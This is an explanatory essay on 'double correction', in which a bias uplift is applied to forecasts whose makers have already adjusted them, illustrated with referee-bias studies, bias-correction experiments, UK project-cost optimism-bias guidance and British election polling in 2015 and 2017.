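# Double correction: applying a bias uplift to forecasts whose makers have already adjusted

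## How news of a forecasting bias gets into later forecasts

When forecasters miss in the same direction year after year, people who rely on their forecasts learn to add a standard amount to compensate. If the forecasters have also read about their misses and adjusted their numbers, that addition corrects part of the error a second time. This mistake, called double correction, can happen wherever one-sided misses attract publicity, as they have with the costs of large building projects, election polls and progress in artificial intelligence.

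Suppose a panel forecasts the pass rate in a national exam each year. For several years its forecasts have been too low by an average of 10 percentage points, for example 60% when 70% of candidates pass. Newspapers report this. The next year the panel again calculates 60%, but its members remember the coverage, add 6 points and publish 66%. A user who knows the panel's record but not about the 6 points adds 10 and plans for 76%. The pass rate is 70% again, so the user's figure is 6 points too high. The user would have done better to use the published forecast, which was only 4 points too low.

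The *bias* of a set of forecasts is the average of outcome minus forecast, so a positive bias means that the forecasts were too low on average. The panel's old bias was +10 points. The user's 10 points are an *uplift*, a correction added from outside and sized from the errors of past forecasts. The panel's 60% is its *base estimate*, the forecast before anyone has added an allowance for risk or past bias. Its 6 points are an *embedded adjustment*, a correction for past bias that is already in the published number, whether or not anybody recorded it. The *absorbed share*, a, is the fraction of the old bias that embedded adjustments have removed, here 6/10 = 0.6. The *remaining bias* is (1 − a) times the old bias, here 4 points. *Double correction* means applying an uplift sized for unadjusted forecasts to forecasts that already contain an adjustment. It overshoots by a times the old bias.

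The value of *a* can exceed 1. If the panel had added 13 points, *a* would have been 1.3 and the remaining bias −3, so a user would have had to subtract 3 points to correct the forecast.

Adding points can also give impossible results near the ends of a percentage scale, since 95% plus 10 points is 105%. Forecasters often avoid this by using *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale with no upper or lower limit. 60% becomes 0.41 and 70% becomes 0.85, so correcting 60% to 70% means adding 0.44. Adding the same amount to the log-odds of 95% gives about 97%.

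### Why a measured bias can go out of date

Applying an uplift assumes that the next error will come from the same process as the old ones. This is a reasonable assumption for a *mechanical baseline*, meaning a forecast from a fixed rule such as extending a trend. Its errors may change because the world changes, but not because of an article about its record. People on a forecasting panel can read such an article and adjust their later forecasts, so publishing a study that measures their bias may make the uplift based on it wrong.

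Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers found that National Basketball Association players had more fouls called against them when the referees were of another race, using records from 1991 to 2002. The finding reached the front page of the *New York Times* in May 2007. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then measured the gap in later seasons. It had been 0.182 extra fouls per 48 minutes of play in the original sample, and was 0.230 in the seasons from 2003 to 2006, before the publicity. In the four seasons after the publicity it was −0.0002. An analyst who had measured the gap in the 2003–2006 seasons and kept subtracting it in the later ones would have created a bias of the same size in the opposite direction.

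That zero is a rough estimate, with a standard error of 0.089, so the true gap could be as large as about 0.17 in either direction. The fall from the earlier seasons is significant only at the 10% level, and refereeing differs from forecasting. But the case follows the sequence that matters here, in which a steady one-sided error changed after a widely read study of it.

Pope and colleagues also looked for anything the league had done about the problem and found nothing. The referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and new referees were no less biased than their colleagues. Mixed-race crews became slightly more common up to 2007 and then slightly less common. League administrators said by phone that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed training or incentives because of it. The researchers concluded that individual referees had most likely changed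 how they made decisions. In the 2018 journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, they are more cautious, and allow that players may have adjusted to the news or that the league may have put pressure on referees. Under any of these explanations, the old measurement no longer applied, and the researchers found no official step that would have warned the analyst.

### Three ways for an adjustment to enter

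The exam panel's 6 points could have entered its forecast through a recorded allowance, a change of method, or a private adjustment.

With a recorded allowance, the panel publishes its base estimate of 60% and a separate line of 6 points for its past record. An outsider with the full document can subtract the 6 points from the uplift, but one with only the headline figure of 66% cannot. The label on an allowance can also mislead. Project estimators add a *contingency*, an allowance for risk, to the base estimate, and it may or may not be related to past bias.

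A change of method is harder for outsiders to measure than an added allowance. The panel might drop an old model that always ran low, or give recent years more weight, much as pollsters revise how they weight their samples after getting an election wrong. The base estimate itself now comes out at 66%. The panel can truthfully say it added nothing, yet most of the old bias has gone. If the panel publishes its methods, an outsider can see that the method changed. Measuring how far the change moved the forecast requires running the old method on the new data, and often only the forecaster has both.

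A forecaster's private adjustment leaves the least trace. A panel member whose first estimate is 60% might remember last year's headlines about the bias and enter 66%, and an outsider sees only the 66%. The typical size of these adjustments depends on how people respond when they learn that their own judgement is biased, which psychologists have studied experimentally since the 1980s.

### What people do when they learn of their own bias

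Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke reviewed the early experiments in a 1994 article on what they called mental contamination, meaning unwanted judgements that come from mental processes people are unaware of or cannot control. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes their survey at length. In some studies, awareness removed the bias (an absorbed share of 1). In others, people adjusted too little (below 1), too much (above 1) or not at all (0).

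In the experiment closest to double correction, people corrected a bias that had already gone. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, gave 56 Ohio State University students a speech in favour of compulsory exams for final-year students. The students first read an interview in which the speaker either praised or disparaged them in comparison with students at the rival University of Michigan. Half of the participants read that the exams might start the next year, which gave them good reason to read the speech carefully. The other half read that the exams were ten years off, and also had to keep a seven-digit number in mind. Among these distracted readers, support for the exams averaged 12.1 after the likable speaker and 6.0 after the dislikable one, on a scale from −16 to +16. Among the careful readers, the two averages were almost the same,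 at 9.0 and 8.4.

Just before giving their ratings, half of the students in each group read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. The careful readers corrected about as much as the distracted ones, although they had almost no bias to correct, so they ended up with the opposite bias and were persuaded more by the dislikable speaker than by the likable one. Across both groups, the instruction raised support after the dislikable speaker from 7.2 to 11.6. Support after the likable speaker fell from 10.6 to 9.3, which was not statistically significant. There were only about seven students for each combination of conditions, so the exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. The direction fits the *flexible correction model*, which Petty and Wegener had been developing since 1993. In this model, people correct for the bias they think they have, by the amount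 they think it has affected them, regardless of their actual bias. Someone who applies an uplift from an old study is in much the same position as the careful readers.

People can correct for an influence without being told to. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993), 83 students wrote down words while sorting musical tones. For some students the words included synonyms of "friendly", for others synonyms of "dishonourable". All of them then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives exam questions to a desperate friend, and rated how likable he was on a nine-point scale. Students who went straight to the rating gave Thomas 6.10 after the friendly words and 4.95 after the dishonourable ones. The other half first answered four questions that reminded them of the tone task but did not mention bias. Their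 ratings showed the opposite pattern, 5.60 after the friendly words and 6.95 after the dishonourable ones. A forecaster who merely comes across an article about past misses may likewise adjust without being asked.

Strack and colleagues suggest two ways people could make such a correction. They can make the judgement afresh without the tainted information, if they have enough other information. Or they can keep the judgement and adjust the answer, which requires some belief about the direction and strength of the influence. The first resembles a forecaster changing method. The second resembles a forecaster privately adjusting the figure, in which case a wrong belief about the size of the bias directly distorts the forecast.

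Wrong beliefs can also leave a correction too small. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) examined anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In its fifth study, 408 students at the University of Virginia estimated how many physicians the local phone book listed. Those who had seen no number first averaged 219. The rest copied down an identification number and judged whether it was above or below the number of physicians. Most of them were also warned, and some were told directly that a large number in their heads would push their estimates up and were asked to be careful. The three groups that got the correct warning before making the comparison still averaged between 487 and 539. Another group averaged 745 before hearing any warning, then lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

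The number raised estimates by about 526 (745 minus 219), and the three warned groups removed roughly 40% to 50% of that increase. This is a crude estimate of a, because the differences between individual anchored groups were not statistically significant. But every warned group clearly stayed well above 219, regardless of when the warning came.

Wilson and Brekke had listed what people need in order to correct a bias properly. They must be aware of the bias, want to remove it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answers to correct for it. The students in the phone-book study had most of these, but nobody had told them how large the bias was. They also tended to think that the number had affected other people more than themselves. In the fourth study of the series, giving people a reason to be accurate, the chance to win a dinner for two, did not weaken the anchor.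 Sometimes people do not want to correct. Partway through the experiment on the exam speech, Michigan beat a previously undefeated Ohio State football team, and Petty and colleagues had to analyse the later sessions separately. The instruction had no effect on the students in those sessions, who may have felt that their dislike of a speaker from Michigan was justified.

Corrections were also small in much larger samples. *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2019) reports seven studies in which more than 7,000 participants in total chose candidates for an honour society. Asking people to avoid one particular bias, such as favouring attractive candidates, reduced that bias slightly (r = .095, where 0 is no effect) and had almost no effect on a bias that the request did not name. If forecasters are similar, news of a miss on one kind of question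 may not change their forecasts on other kinds. The exam panel could correct its pass-rate forecasts and go on forecasting university admissions as before, and a user would then need a separate value of a for each.

Forecasters have one advantage over the students in these experiments. A published record of errors shows the size of the bias as well as its direction, and the phone-book students didn't know the size. But the published figure is usually an average over a group. A panel member who was only 3 points low may add far too much after reading that the panel was 10 low, and a colleague who was 15 low may decide that the article is about the others. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect some adjustment after a well-publicised miss, but they can't be used to predict its size.

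It is worth asking forecasters whether they have already adjusted, but they may sincerely give the wrong answer. In the exam-speech experiment, even students who had received no instruction said they had tried to ignore the speaker. They rated their effort at 6.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.2 for students who had received the instruction. In the phone-book study, participants who said that the identification number had not affected them averaged 365, compared with 219 for people who never saw one. Petty and colleagues add that corrections may become less conscious with practice. A forecaster who has spent several years adjusting upward after a run of low forecasts may now think of the higher number as their unadjusted forecast.

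## Checking a project estimate for contingency already inside it

When estimators record their allowances, a user can find them by reading the documents. British public construction is a good example because the government has published both its uplifts and much of the evidence behind them. An uplift calculated from past estimates fits a new estimate only if the new one is of the same kind. Before applying an uplift, a user needs to find out whether the past estimates already included money for risk, and whether the new one does.

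### Uplifts, risk assessments and contingency

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) is the manual that UK government departments must follow when they propose significant public spending. It requires practitioners to raise their cost estimates to allow for *optimism bias*, the tendency of appraisals to be too optimistic about key assumptions. An organisation with good records of its own should base the uplift on them. Others can use a generic percentage from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which is based on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 study of past projects.

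*TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), part of the Department for Transport's Transport Analysis Guidance, gives transport planners more detailed instructions. Its uplifts come from *reference class forecasting*, in which analysts use the spread of overruns on similar finished projects to predict the overrun on the next one, without needing to know why that project might go wrong.

A *quantitative risk assessment* (QRA) starts with the risks of the particular project. The team lists what could go wrong, estimates the cost and likelihood of each problem, and combines these estimates into a range of possible total costs, often by computer simulation. In one example from the Department for Transport, a base estimate of £280,000 becomes a range with an average of £320,000, and the project has only a 12% chance of staying within £280,000. The economic appraisal uses the average of the range, or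 QRA mean, which in this example is already 14% above the base estimate.

A team may set its contingency from a QRA or add a round percentage. A figure labelled only "estimated cost" could therefore be a bare estimate, a QRA mean, an estimate plus a round percentage, or an estimate already uplifted for optimism bias.

### What Network Rail's estimates already held

*Optimism Bias Study* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2015) compared estimates with final costs for 2,050 projects at Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. The University College London study, done for the Department for Transport, used 2,460 estimates made at five planning stages, from defining the project (stage 1) to detailed design (stage 5).

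The estimates compared already included an allowance for risk, because Network Rail budgets with an "anticipated final cost" (AFC). Under its guidelines, the AFC is the point estimate (the most likely cost) plus 60% at stage 1 and plus 40% at stage 2. From stage 3 onwards, it is the QRA mean.

| Planning stage | What the AFC is, by guideline | Average overrun above the AFC | Uplift needed on the point estimate |
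|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Point estimate plus 60% | 3% | 64% |
| 2 | Point estimate plus 40% | 17% | 63% |
| 3 | QRA mean | 18% | – |
| 4 | QRA mean | 9% | – |
| 5 | QRA mean | 4% | – |

The last column is the allowance multiplied by the overrun. At stage 1 that is 1.60 × 1.03, or about 1.65 (the study's 64% comes from unrounded figures). De Reyck and colleagues recommended applying a single uplift of 64% to the point estimate at stages 1 and 2.

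Suppose a stage 1 project has a point estimate of £100m. Network Rail's allowance raises this to an AFC of £160m, and the average overrun of 3% brings the expected cost to about £165m. Adding 64% to the £100m gives almost the same figure, £164m. But a user who has only the AFC and finds "64%" in the study's summary table would add 64% to the £160m and get £262m, which is about £98m too much.

In the terms defined earlier, the old bias on this project is £65m, the embedded adjustment is £60m and the absorbed share is about 0.93. The overshoot is more than £60m because the user has also applied the 64% uplift to the contingency. Because the uplift is a percentage, the user's figure is too high by the factor the estimators had already applied, about 1.6.

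Network Rail lowered its allowance to 40% at stage 2, as if the estimates had improved, but in this sample the bare estimates were about as biased as at stage 1. A £100m point estimate became £140m with the allowance but needed to be about £164m, so the absorbed share was only 0.63. However, the sample had only 51 estimates at stage 2, against 544 at stage 1.

The absorbed share can also exceed 1. Among enhancement projects Network Rail carried out without a consortium of contractors, final costs averaged 12% below the stage 1 AFC. These projects needed an uplift of only 41% on the point estimate but had received 60%, so *a* was about 1.5. This figure is rough because the group had fewer than 30 projects, but adding even a small uplift to those AFCs would have made them less accurate.

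A user with only an AFC can still correct it properly by using the second set of uplifts that De Reyck and colleagues gave, 3% at stage 1 and 17% at stage 2. The Department for Transport warned in a covering note to the study that an optimism-bias level of 20% did not mean that costs had been under-forecast by 20%, because the comparison left out the contingency.

An appraiser who overcorrects may reject a project worth building, for example by putting £262m into the cost-benefit calculation for a £165m project. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) quotes a complaint from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects. The complaint was about large allowances in general, but applying one twice would make the distortion worse.

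### How solid the 64% is

Network Rail did not record the allowance in each AFC separately, so De Reyck and colleagues could not observe the point estimates for stages 1 and 2. They reconstructed these estimates by assuming that everyone had added 60% or 40%, although they knew that the real additions varied by project. At later stages, some teams had used a more cautious figure than the QRA mean, or had skipped the QRA and added a contingency instead.

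The study argues that its results hold as long as estimators followed the guidelines on average. This is nearly right, but the size of the allowance must also be unrelated to the size of the later overrun. If the average allowance at stage 1 was 50% rather than 60%, the point estimates needed an uplift of about 55%, not 64%. The study's 90% confidence interval for the 64% uplift is only 62% to 66% because it reflects the limited number of projects and takes the allowances of 60% and 40% as given.

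The 3% doesn't depend on this assumption, because the researchers measured it directly against figures in Network Rail's database. It is therefore the better choice for a user who has an AFC from the same kind of project, and it also avoids the double correction.

Both figures depend on which projects the researchers kept. They removed entries with overruns above 500% or underruns of more than 50%, which they attributed to typing errors or major changes in what the project was meant to build. They left open whether such changes should count as optimism bias. Adding one project with a 600% overrun would have raised the stage 1 average by about 1.1 percentage points, and adding three would have roughly doubled it.

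De Reyck and colleagues also dropped all projects from before 2009. They expected later forecasts to be more accurate because Network Rail had introduced a more standardised way of costing repeated work between 2006 and 2008, and because official uplifts had been adopted. The uplifts they found were required for older and newer projects differed significantly overall. An uplift can therefore go out of date even when its baseline keeps the same name.

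These were also mostly small projects, with a median final cost of £509,000. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later analysed 5,294 completed Network Rail projects and got the same results (*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, 2020). It advised using the 2015 uplifts only for maintenance and enhancement work, which it suggested defining as projects with a base cost below £7m.

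### Most projects finished within the estimate

At stage 1, 52% of the projects cost less than their AFC, 26% cost exactly the same and 22% cost more. Yet the average project overran by 3%.

This happens because a project can overrun by far more than it can underrun, and one project in twenty overran by more than half. If the 52% that cost less had come in 10% under on average, the 22% that cost more would have had to overrun by an average of 37% to produce the 3% average across all projects.

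Bias here means average error, so the stage 1 AFCs were still slightly too low, although the median project came in slightly under its AFC and needed no uplift. Someone who checked for overcorrection by counting how many projects stayed within the estimate would conclude that the allowance was too generous and cut it, when correcting the average error would mean raising it slightly.

The right figure depends on who bears the overruns. A body that pays for hundreds of projects needs the mean, because the few very expensive ones come out of the same budget as the rest. Someone who wants to know whether a single project will probably stay within a figure needs the median, and someone who wants to be 80% sure needs the 80th percentile. For UK roads at the earliest business case, Oxford Global Projects put the mean overrun at 46%, the median at 18% and the 80th percentile at 98%, so a £100m estimate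 would become £146m, £118m or £198m. The consultancy recommends the mean for economic appraisals, after leaving out the top and bottom 5% of projects because the distributions are skewed.

It also reports that median overruns stay the same from the first business case to the last, and that only the extreme cases change. This finding needs some caution, because the 80th percentile is 61 percentage points higher at the first business case than at the last for all five project types: rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, and rolling stock. Five separate samples are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the consultancy probably added one common allowance for early stages to all five.

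The 26% of projects that cost exactly their AFC are also a problem, because final costs should scatter around an estimate. De Reyck and colleagues suspected that some managers had spent the contingency because it was available, or had cut the project's scope when they reached the limit. If so, the AFC was partly a target, and some of its accuracy came from people making the cost fit. A project with a smaller allowance might then have cost less. The researchers therefore advised against adding uplifts to individual project budgets. They suggested using an uplift to test whether a project is still worthwhile at the higher cost, and holding any contingency centrally for a group of projects.

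### The change of baseline in transport guidance

For years, official guidance told transport planners to add optimism-bias uplifts to cost estimates that already allowed for risk. The Department for Transport's *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs* (2006) has a section on adjusting "(Risk-Adjusted) Investment Costs" for optimism bias. By 2014 the rail guidance applied uplifts of 66%, 50% and 40% to the point estimate at stages 1 to 3, and of 18% and 6% to the QRA mean at stages 4 and 5. De Reyck and colleagues kept both baselines but moved stage 3 to the QRA mean, because Network Rail now carried out risk assessments at that stage too.

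It can be correct to apply an uplift to a QRA mean. The 2015 uplifts of 18%, 9% and 4% should be applied there because they measure how far final costs exceeded QRA means. Oxford Global Projects, however, removed contingency from the old estimates before calculating the overruns, so its uplifts already cover the costs that a risk assessment tries to predict. It told users to apply them to the base cost and never to a figure such as the QRA mean.

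The Department for Transport adopted the new percentages in July 2021 and changed the rule to use base costs instead of QRA means. Its *Forthcoming Change to TAG* (2022) describes the switch and records clarifications in November 2021 and May 2022. Planners had apparently found the rule hard to follow.

The 2024 edition of unit A1.2 has a worked example for a local road with a base cost of £24.60m. A risk assessment adds £4.50m, for a total of £29.10m. Applying the standard 23% uplift to the base cost instead gives £30.25m. The planner compares the two totals and reports only one, here the £30.25m. Someone who followed the old rule with the new percentage would add 23% to the £29.10m and get £35.79m, which is 18% too high.

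The example then adds another 4.3% to the £30.25m. This is not a double correction, because the two uplifts correct different errors. The 23% covers overruns measured after removing general inflation, and the 4.3% covers past optimism in forecasts of construction prices.

In the unit, the Department for Transport tells planners that a risk assessment does not remove the need to adjust for optimism bias, but that they can report only one cost estimate. It wants them to calculate both the uplifted figure and the risk-assessed figure and learn from the difference. If the uplifted figure is higher, the difference may reflect problems that nobody could have listed in advance. If the risk-assessed figure is higher, the project may be riskier than those used to derive the uplift, and the planner may need an uplift from higher up the range. The rule against adding an uplift on top of a risk allowance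 has one exception. A planner with strong evidence for a purpose-built uplift may add it to the base cost and risk allowance together, because such an uplift may have been designed to cover only what the risk assessment leaves out.

Planners of small rail projects can still make the opposite mistake and correct too little. The unit refers them to the 2015 uplifts, but its general instruction is to apply uplifts to the base cost. Suppose a stage 3 project has a base cost of £5m and a QRA mean of £6m. The 2015 uplift of 18% is meant for the QRA mean, which already includes an allowance for risk, and gives £7.08m. If the planner applies it to the base cost, which has no such allowance, the result is £5.90m, less than the QRA mean before any uplift.

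The web page for the Department for Transport's *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* lists the previous version as May 2024, so planners should check the current wording. The changes announced in the Department's *Forthcoming change* (2026) align transport guidance with the new Green Book but do not alter the guidance on optimism bias.

### Option Spruce

HM Treasury combines uplifts with risks differently, by letting a project team reduce the uplift as the team deals with specific risks. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary infrastructure project called Option Spruce.

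Spruce has an initial cost of £100m. As a non-standard civil engineering project it gets an uplift of 66%, or £66m, for a total of £166m. The team then identifies a risk that would add £30m, and spends £10m on a measure that fully prevents it. The initial cost rises to £110m and the uplift falls to £36m. No identified risks remain, so the contingency is also £36m, and the total is £146m. The £20m fall in the total matches the £30m avoided less the £10m spent.

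If the team identifies the £30m risk but does nothing about it, the total estimate rises by £30m even though the project has not changed. HM Treasury defines contingency as the remaining optimism-bias adjustment plus the value of any remaining risk, and the remaining adjustment as the original one minus the risks that the team has prevented. Here the team has prevented nothing, so the adjustment stays at £66m and the remaining risk is £30m. Contingency becomes £96m and the total £196m, compared with £166m before the team identified the risk.

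Under this rule, preventing the £30m risk lowers the contingency from £96m to £36m, a fall of £60m. Each pound of prevented risk comes off twice, once from the remaining risk and once from the uplift. A team that compared the two totals would think that its £10m measure had saved £50m net, when it had saved £20m. It might even pay £50m to prevent a £30m risk. (The example gives no probability for the risk. If the team valued it at £15m because it had a 50% chance of happening, the double count would be £15m.)

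The £96m would be right if the £66m did not already include the £30m. But the Treasury takes £30m off the uplift when the team prevents the risk, which makes sense only if the uplift included that £30m to begin with. The contingency is still £66m if the uplift covers only costs nobody has foreseen, because the £30m should then leave the uplift as soon as the team identifies the risk, whether or not it then prevents it. That leaves an uplift of £36m, plus £30m for the identified risk. A risk peculiar to Spruce, of a kind that the projects behind the 66% never faced, could justify an extra £30m, but then preventing it would be no reason to cut the uplift.

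In the overview chapter of the main Green Book, HM Treasury tells practitioners to include the costs that arise when risks materialise and, two paragraphs later, to adjust explicitly for optimism bias. The chapter does not settle how to treat a risk that falls under both instructions. Until the Treasury clarifies the rule, it is safer to start with the original uplift, subtract only what the team has actually prevented, and add identified risks only if they are clearly outside the experience behind the uplift. For Spruce, this gives £36m with prevention and £66m without it.

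### When estimators' own allowances are too small

Many people who work on large projects worry about the opposite mistake, because they have seen teams remove the uplift on the grounds that the risks are now well understood, and then overspend anyway. A London School of Economics blog post makes this case about High Speed 2, the railway planned to link London with cities further north. Its estimated cost rose from £50bn to £80bn and then, by 2020, to £106bn. The post lists insufficient allowance for optimism bias as one of several causes, and says officials consistently kept the uplifts low because they believed the risks had been identified. The rising totals cannot show how much of the increase came from the low uplifts.

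The Network Rail data give firmer support. The AFCs at stage 3 were QRA means, so teams had already listed and priced their risks, yet final costs were still 18% higher on average, and 33% higher for renewals carried out by consortia. De Reyck and colleagues thought the estimators had probably set their ranges too narrow, with worst cases that were not bad enough. The Department for Transport warns that whatever makes people optimistic about the base cost is likely to affect their risk assessment too.

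Option Spruce has the same weakness. The uplift falls by £30m because the team says its £10m measure will fully prevent the risk. If the measure prevents only a third of the risk, the contingency is £20m short. The people who judge how well such measures will work are usually the ones whose optimism the uplift was meant to correct.

A risk allowance is not enough reason to drop the uplift, but applying the whole uplift on top of it assumes that the allowance corrects none of the bias. Network Rail's stage 3 estimates still had a bias of 18% after risk assessment, so a user should add 18% to estimates that already include the allowance. Measuring the remaining bias requires past estimates of the same kind, which is why De Reyck and colleagues urged Network Rail to record its allowances separately.

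Where nobody has measured the remaining bias, the transport rule gives reasonable protection. The user calculates two totals, one adding the full uplift to the base cost and the other adding the risk assessment. For Spruce, with its risk identified but not prevented, the totals are £166m and £130m. The Department for Transport expects the uplifted total to be higher as a rule, and expects planners to report it in most cases. Choosing £166m guards against a risk assessment that is too small, without counting the £30m twice.

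## What British pollsters' raw figures showed in 2015 and 2017

British pollsters record their adjustments more fully than most project estimators do. Members of the British Polling Council, the industry's association, release detailed tables with their polls. An outsider can usually use these to work out how many respondents named each party before any adjustment, compare that with the published figure, and see which step introduced an error.

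A pollster starts with a sample of perhaps 1,000 or 2,000 people, then applies weights so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. Many pollsters also weight by how respondents say they voted last time. About a third of eligible voters will not vote, so pollsters also weight respondents by how likely they are to turn out. They can correct for a past error at any of these steps.

The forecast here is the Conservative lead over Labour, in percentage points. A positive error means the Conservatives did better in the election than in the polls.

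### The 2015 error was already in the samples

The final polls before the general election of May 2015 had the Conservatives and Labour tied at an average of 34% each. The Conservatives won 37.8% of the vote in Great Britain and Labour 31.2%, a lead of 6.6 points. The British Polling Council and the Market Research Society set up an independent inquiry, which obtained the individual responses behind the polls of all nine council members. *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls* (Sturgis, Baker and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the main cause of the error was unrepresentative samples. The pollsters had interviewed too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives, and their weighting did little to correct this. John Curtice, the council's president, later pointed out in The Conversation that the raw figures had shown the same tie as the published ones.

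The inquiry compared the polls with two academic surveys, whose interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses and went back several times if nobody answered. The surveys found Conservative leads of 7 and 6 points. They took place after the election, when some people may claim to have voted for the winner, but when pollsters re-interviewed their own respondents after the election, they still found leads that were much too small.

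Turnout weighting made little difference. Sturgis and colleagues recalculated the final polls using only respondents who later said they had voted. The published figures had ranged from a Labour lead of 2.7 points to a Conservative lead of 0.7. With this near-perfect knowledge of who voted, they ranged from a Labour lead of 2.1 to a Conservative lead of 0.5. Late changes of mind explained at most about one point of the error. The inquiry still advised pollsters to review their turnout methods, because those methods relied too heavily on what people said about how likely they were to vote.

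### Two repairs for the same fault

The samples were especially unrepresentative of young people, who leaned towards Labour. A week before the June 2017 election, Anthony Wells of the polling firm YouGov wrote in *The pollsters’ experimental election* (2017) that the young people who took part in the 2015 polls were too interested in politics and too likely to vote, so the polls counted too many young voters. Some firms responded by recruiting people who cared less about politics. Others changed their turnout models to assume that as few young people would vote as in 2015.

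Either repair could work alone. Suppose 50 out of every 100 young adults will vote, but 70 out of 100 in a pollster's sample say they will. The pollster can recruit less engaged people until only 50 say so, or keep the sample and count each young person who says so as five-sevenths of a voter, which also gives 50. A pollster who does both ends up with about 36. Scaling young voters to a fixed total of 50 avoids this error, but it fails if youth turnout changes.

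The British Polling Council published a list of each firm's changes during the 2017 campaign. YouGov worked mainly on its samples. ComRes rejected the inquiry's diagnosis and decided that turnout was the critical problem, so it built a model that predicted turnout from age and social grade. In ComRes's first poll after the 2015 election, the model raised the Conservative lead from 8 points to 12, Daily Research News Online reported. ICM made changes at almost every step. It set quotas for past vote, weighted by interest in politics and matched turnout in each age and class group to 2015 levels. It also assumed that respondents who would reveal neither their current choice nor their previous vote were 20% more likely to vote Conservative and 20% less likely to vote Labour.

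ComRes supported its new model by calculating that the model would have produced a 5-point Conservative lead in the firm's final 2015 poll. Ipsos MORI likewise said that its new turnout filter would have made its 2015 figures more accurate. Such a test shows that a change would have removed much of the error from the old samples, but not how much error new samples will have.

### Where the 2017 error came in

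The final 2017 polls put the Conservatives 7.9 points ahead on average, but the party won by only 2.5, according to the British Polling Council (2017). The polls were almost exactly right about the Conservative share but underestimated Labour's by 5.2 points. Curtice found in the pollsters' tables that the Conservatives were only about 1 point ahead in the unweighted data. The adjustments added about 7 points to the lead, when 2 would have been enough.

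Much of the increase came from turnout weighting. In the last week of the campaign, Sturgis and Jennings (2017) compared eleven recent polls before and after this step and found that it raised the average Conservative lead from 5.3 points to 9.7. In 2015 it had added less than 1 point. Their "before" figures already included weights for demographics and past vote, so they start higher than Curtice's raw figure. If turnout weighting also added about 4.4 points to the final polls, their average lead without it would have been 3.5, only a point above the result. This estimate is rough because most of the eleven polls were a week or more older than the final ones.

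The table shows the eight firms that appear in both sets of figures.

| Firm | Late poll, before turnout weighting | Late poll, after turnout weighting | Final poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survation (phone) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Kantar | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| YouGov | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Opinium | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Panelbase | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Ipsos MORI | −3 | 5 | 8 |
| ComRes | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| ICM | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The firms whose turnout weights added most tended to finish furthest from the true lead of 2.5. BBC's *How wrong was the election polling?* picks out ICM and ComRes as having taken the strongest measures against the 2015 error, and puts the miss down partly to "fighting the last war". (BMG, which Sturgis and Jennings did not include, had the highest final lead, at 13 points.)

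Survation came closest in 2017, and the BBC notes that it had made no significant changes since 2015. But its phone method had not failed in 2015. On the day before that election, a Survation phone poll found the Conservatives ahead by 37% to 31%, close to the result, but the firm did not publish it until after the vote. Sturgis and colleagues suspected that the poll was accurate by luck, since all the interviews took place in six hours on one day. Either way, Survation had no reason to correct that method in 2017. The other firms could not have expected the same success from keeping their 2015 methods.

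Kantar came second with one of the more elaborate turnout models, so modelling turnout did not always do harm. Prosser and Mellon (2018), in *The Twilight of the Polls?*, note that Kantar put expected turnout into the same weighting calculation as its demographic targets. ICM first weighted its sample to match the whole population and then adjusted each group for turnout, which increased its error. A single calculation can allow for what the other weights have already done, which may be why Kantar's version worked better, but Prosser and Mellon say the differences need considerably more research.

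At the end of May 2017, YouGov showed a Conservative lead of 3 points, only 1 of which came from its turnout weights. Its final poll showed a lead of 7. The Independent's *A year ago, the opinion polls fooled us* (2018) says that YouGov's conventional poll would have pointed to a hung parliament, the actual outcome, if the firm had not adjusted it. YouGov also had a model of individual seats that predicted a hung parliament, but the firm's managers did not believe it.

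### Late swing and young voters

Wells reviewed the miss a year later and, according to The Independent's summary, found that the pollsters had repaired their samples and would have been roughly right if they had stopped there. Sturgis partly agreed in evidence to Parliament, reported in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Political Polling Committee* (2020). He called it ironic that his own inquiry's advice on turnout had made the 2017 polls worse, but did not think the advice explained the whole error. Prosser and Mellon also thought that inaccurate turnout filtering had increased the error, but warned in 2018 that it was too early to be sure.

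The firms' later behaviour fits this explanation. Five of them presented reviews of their performance at the British Polling Council's conference, *The Polls in the 2017 Election* (2018). By the 2019 election, ComRes had dropped its turnout model and Ipsos MORI no longer matched turnout by age and housing tenure to 2015 levels.

The raw figures are evidence against a large late swing to Labour, which could also have made accurate polls look wrong. They came from the same interviews as the published figures and already showed a close race. If many voters had moved to Labour after those interviews, the raw Conservative lead should have been larger than the final one, but it was smaller. Raw samples usually lean towards Labour, which could have hidden a swing of a point or two. A 5-point swing is much harder to reconcile with Survation's final poll, which had a 1-point Conservative lead from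 interviews on the last two days.

Unusual youth turnout is a more serious rival explanation. The Open University's *How good were the pollsters predictions* says that turnout among the young "rocketed" in 2017. If so, the turnout models would have been wrong even with the old samples, because they assumed a repeat of 2015. After the election, YouGov estimated that 57% of people aged 18 and 19 and 59% of those aged 20 to 24 had voted, considerably more than estimates for young people in 2015.

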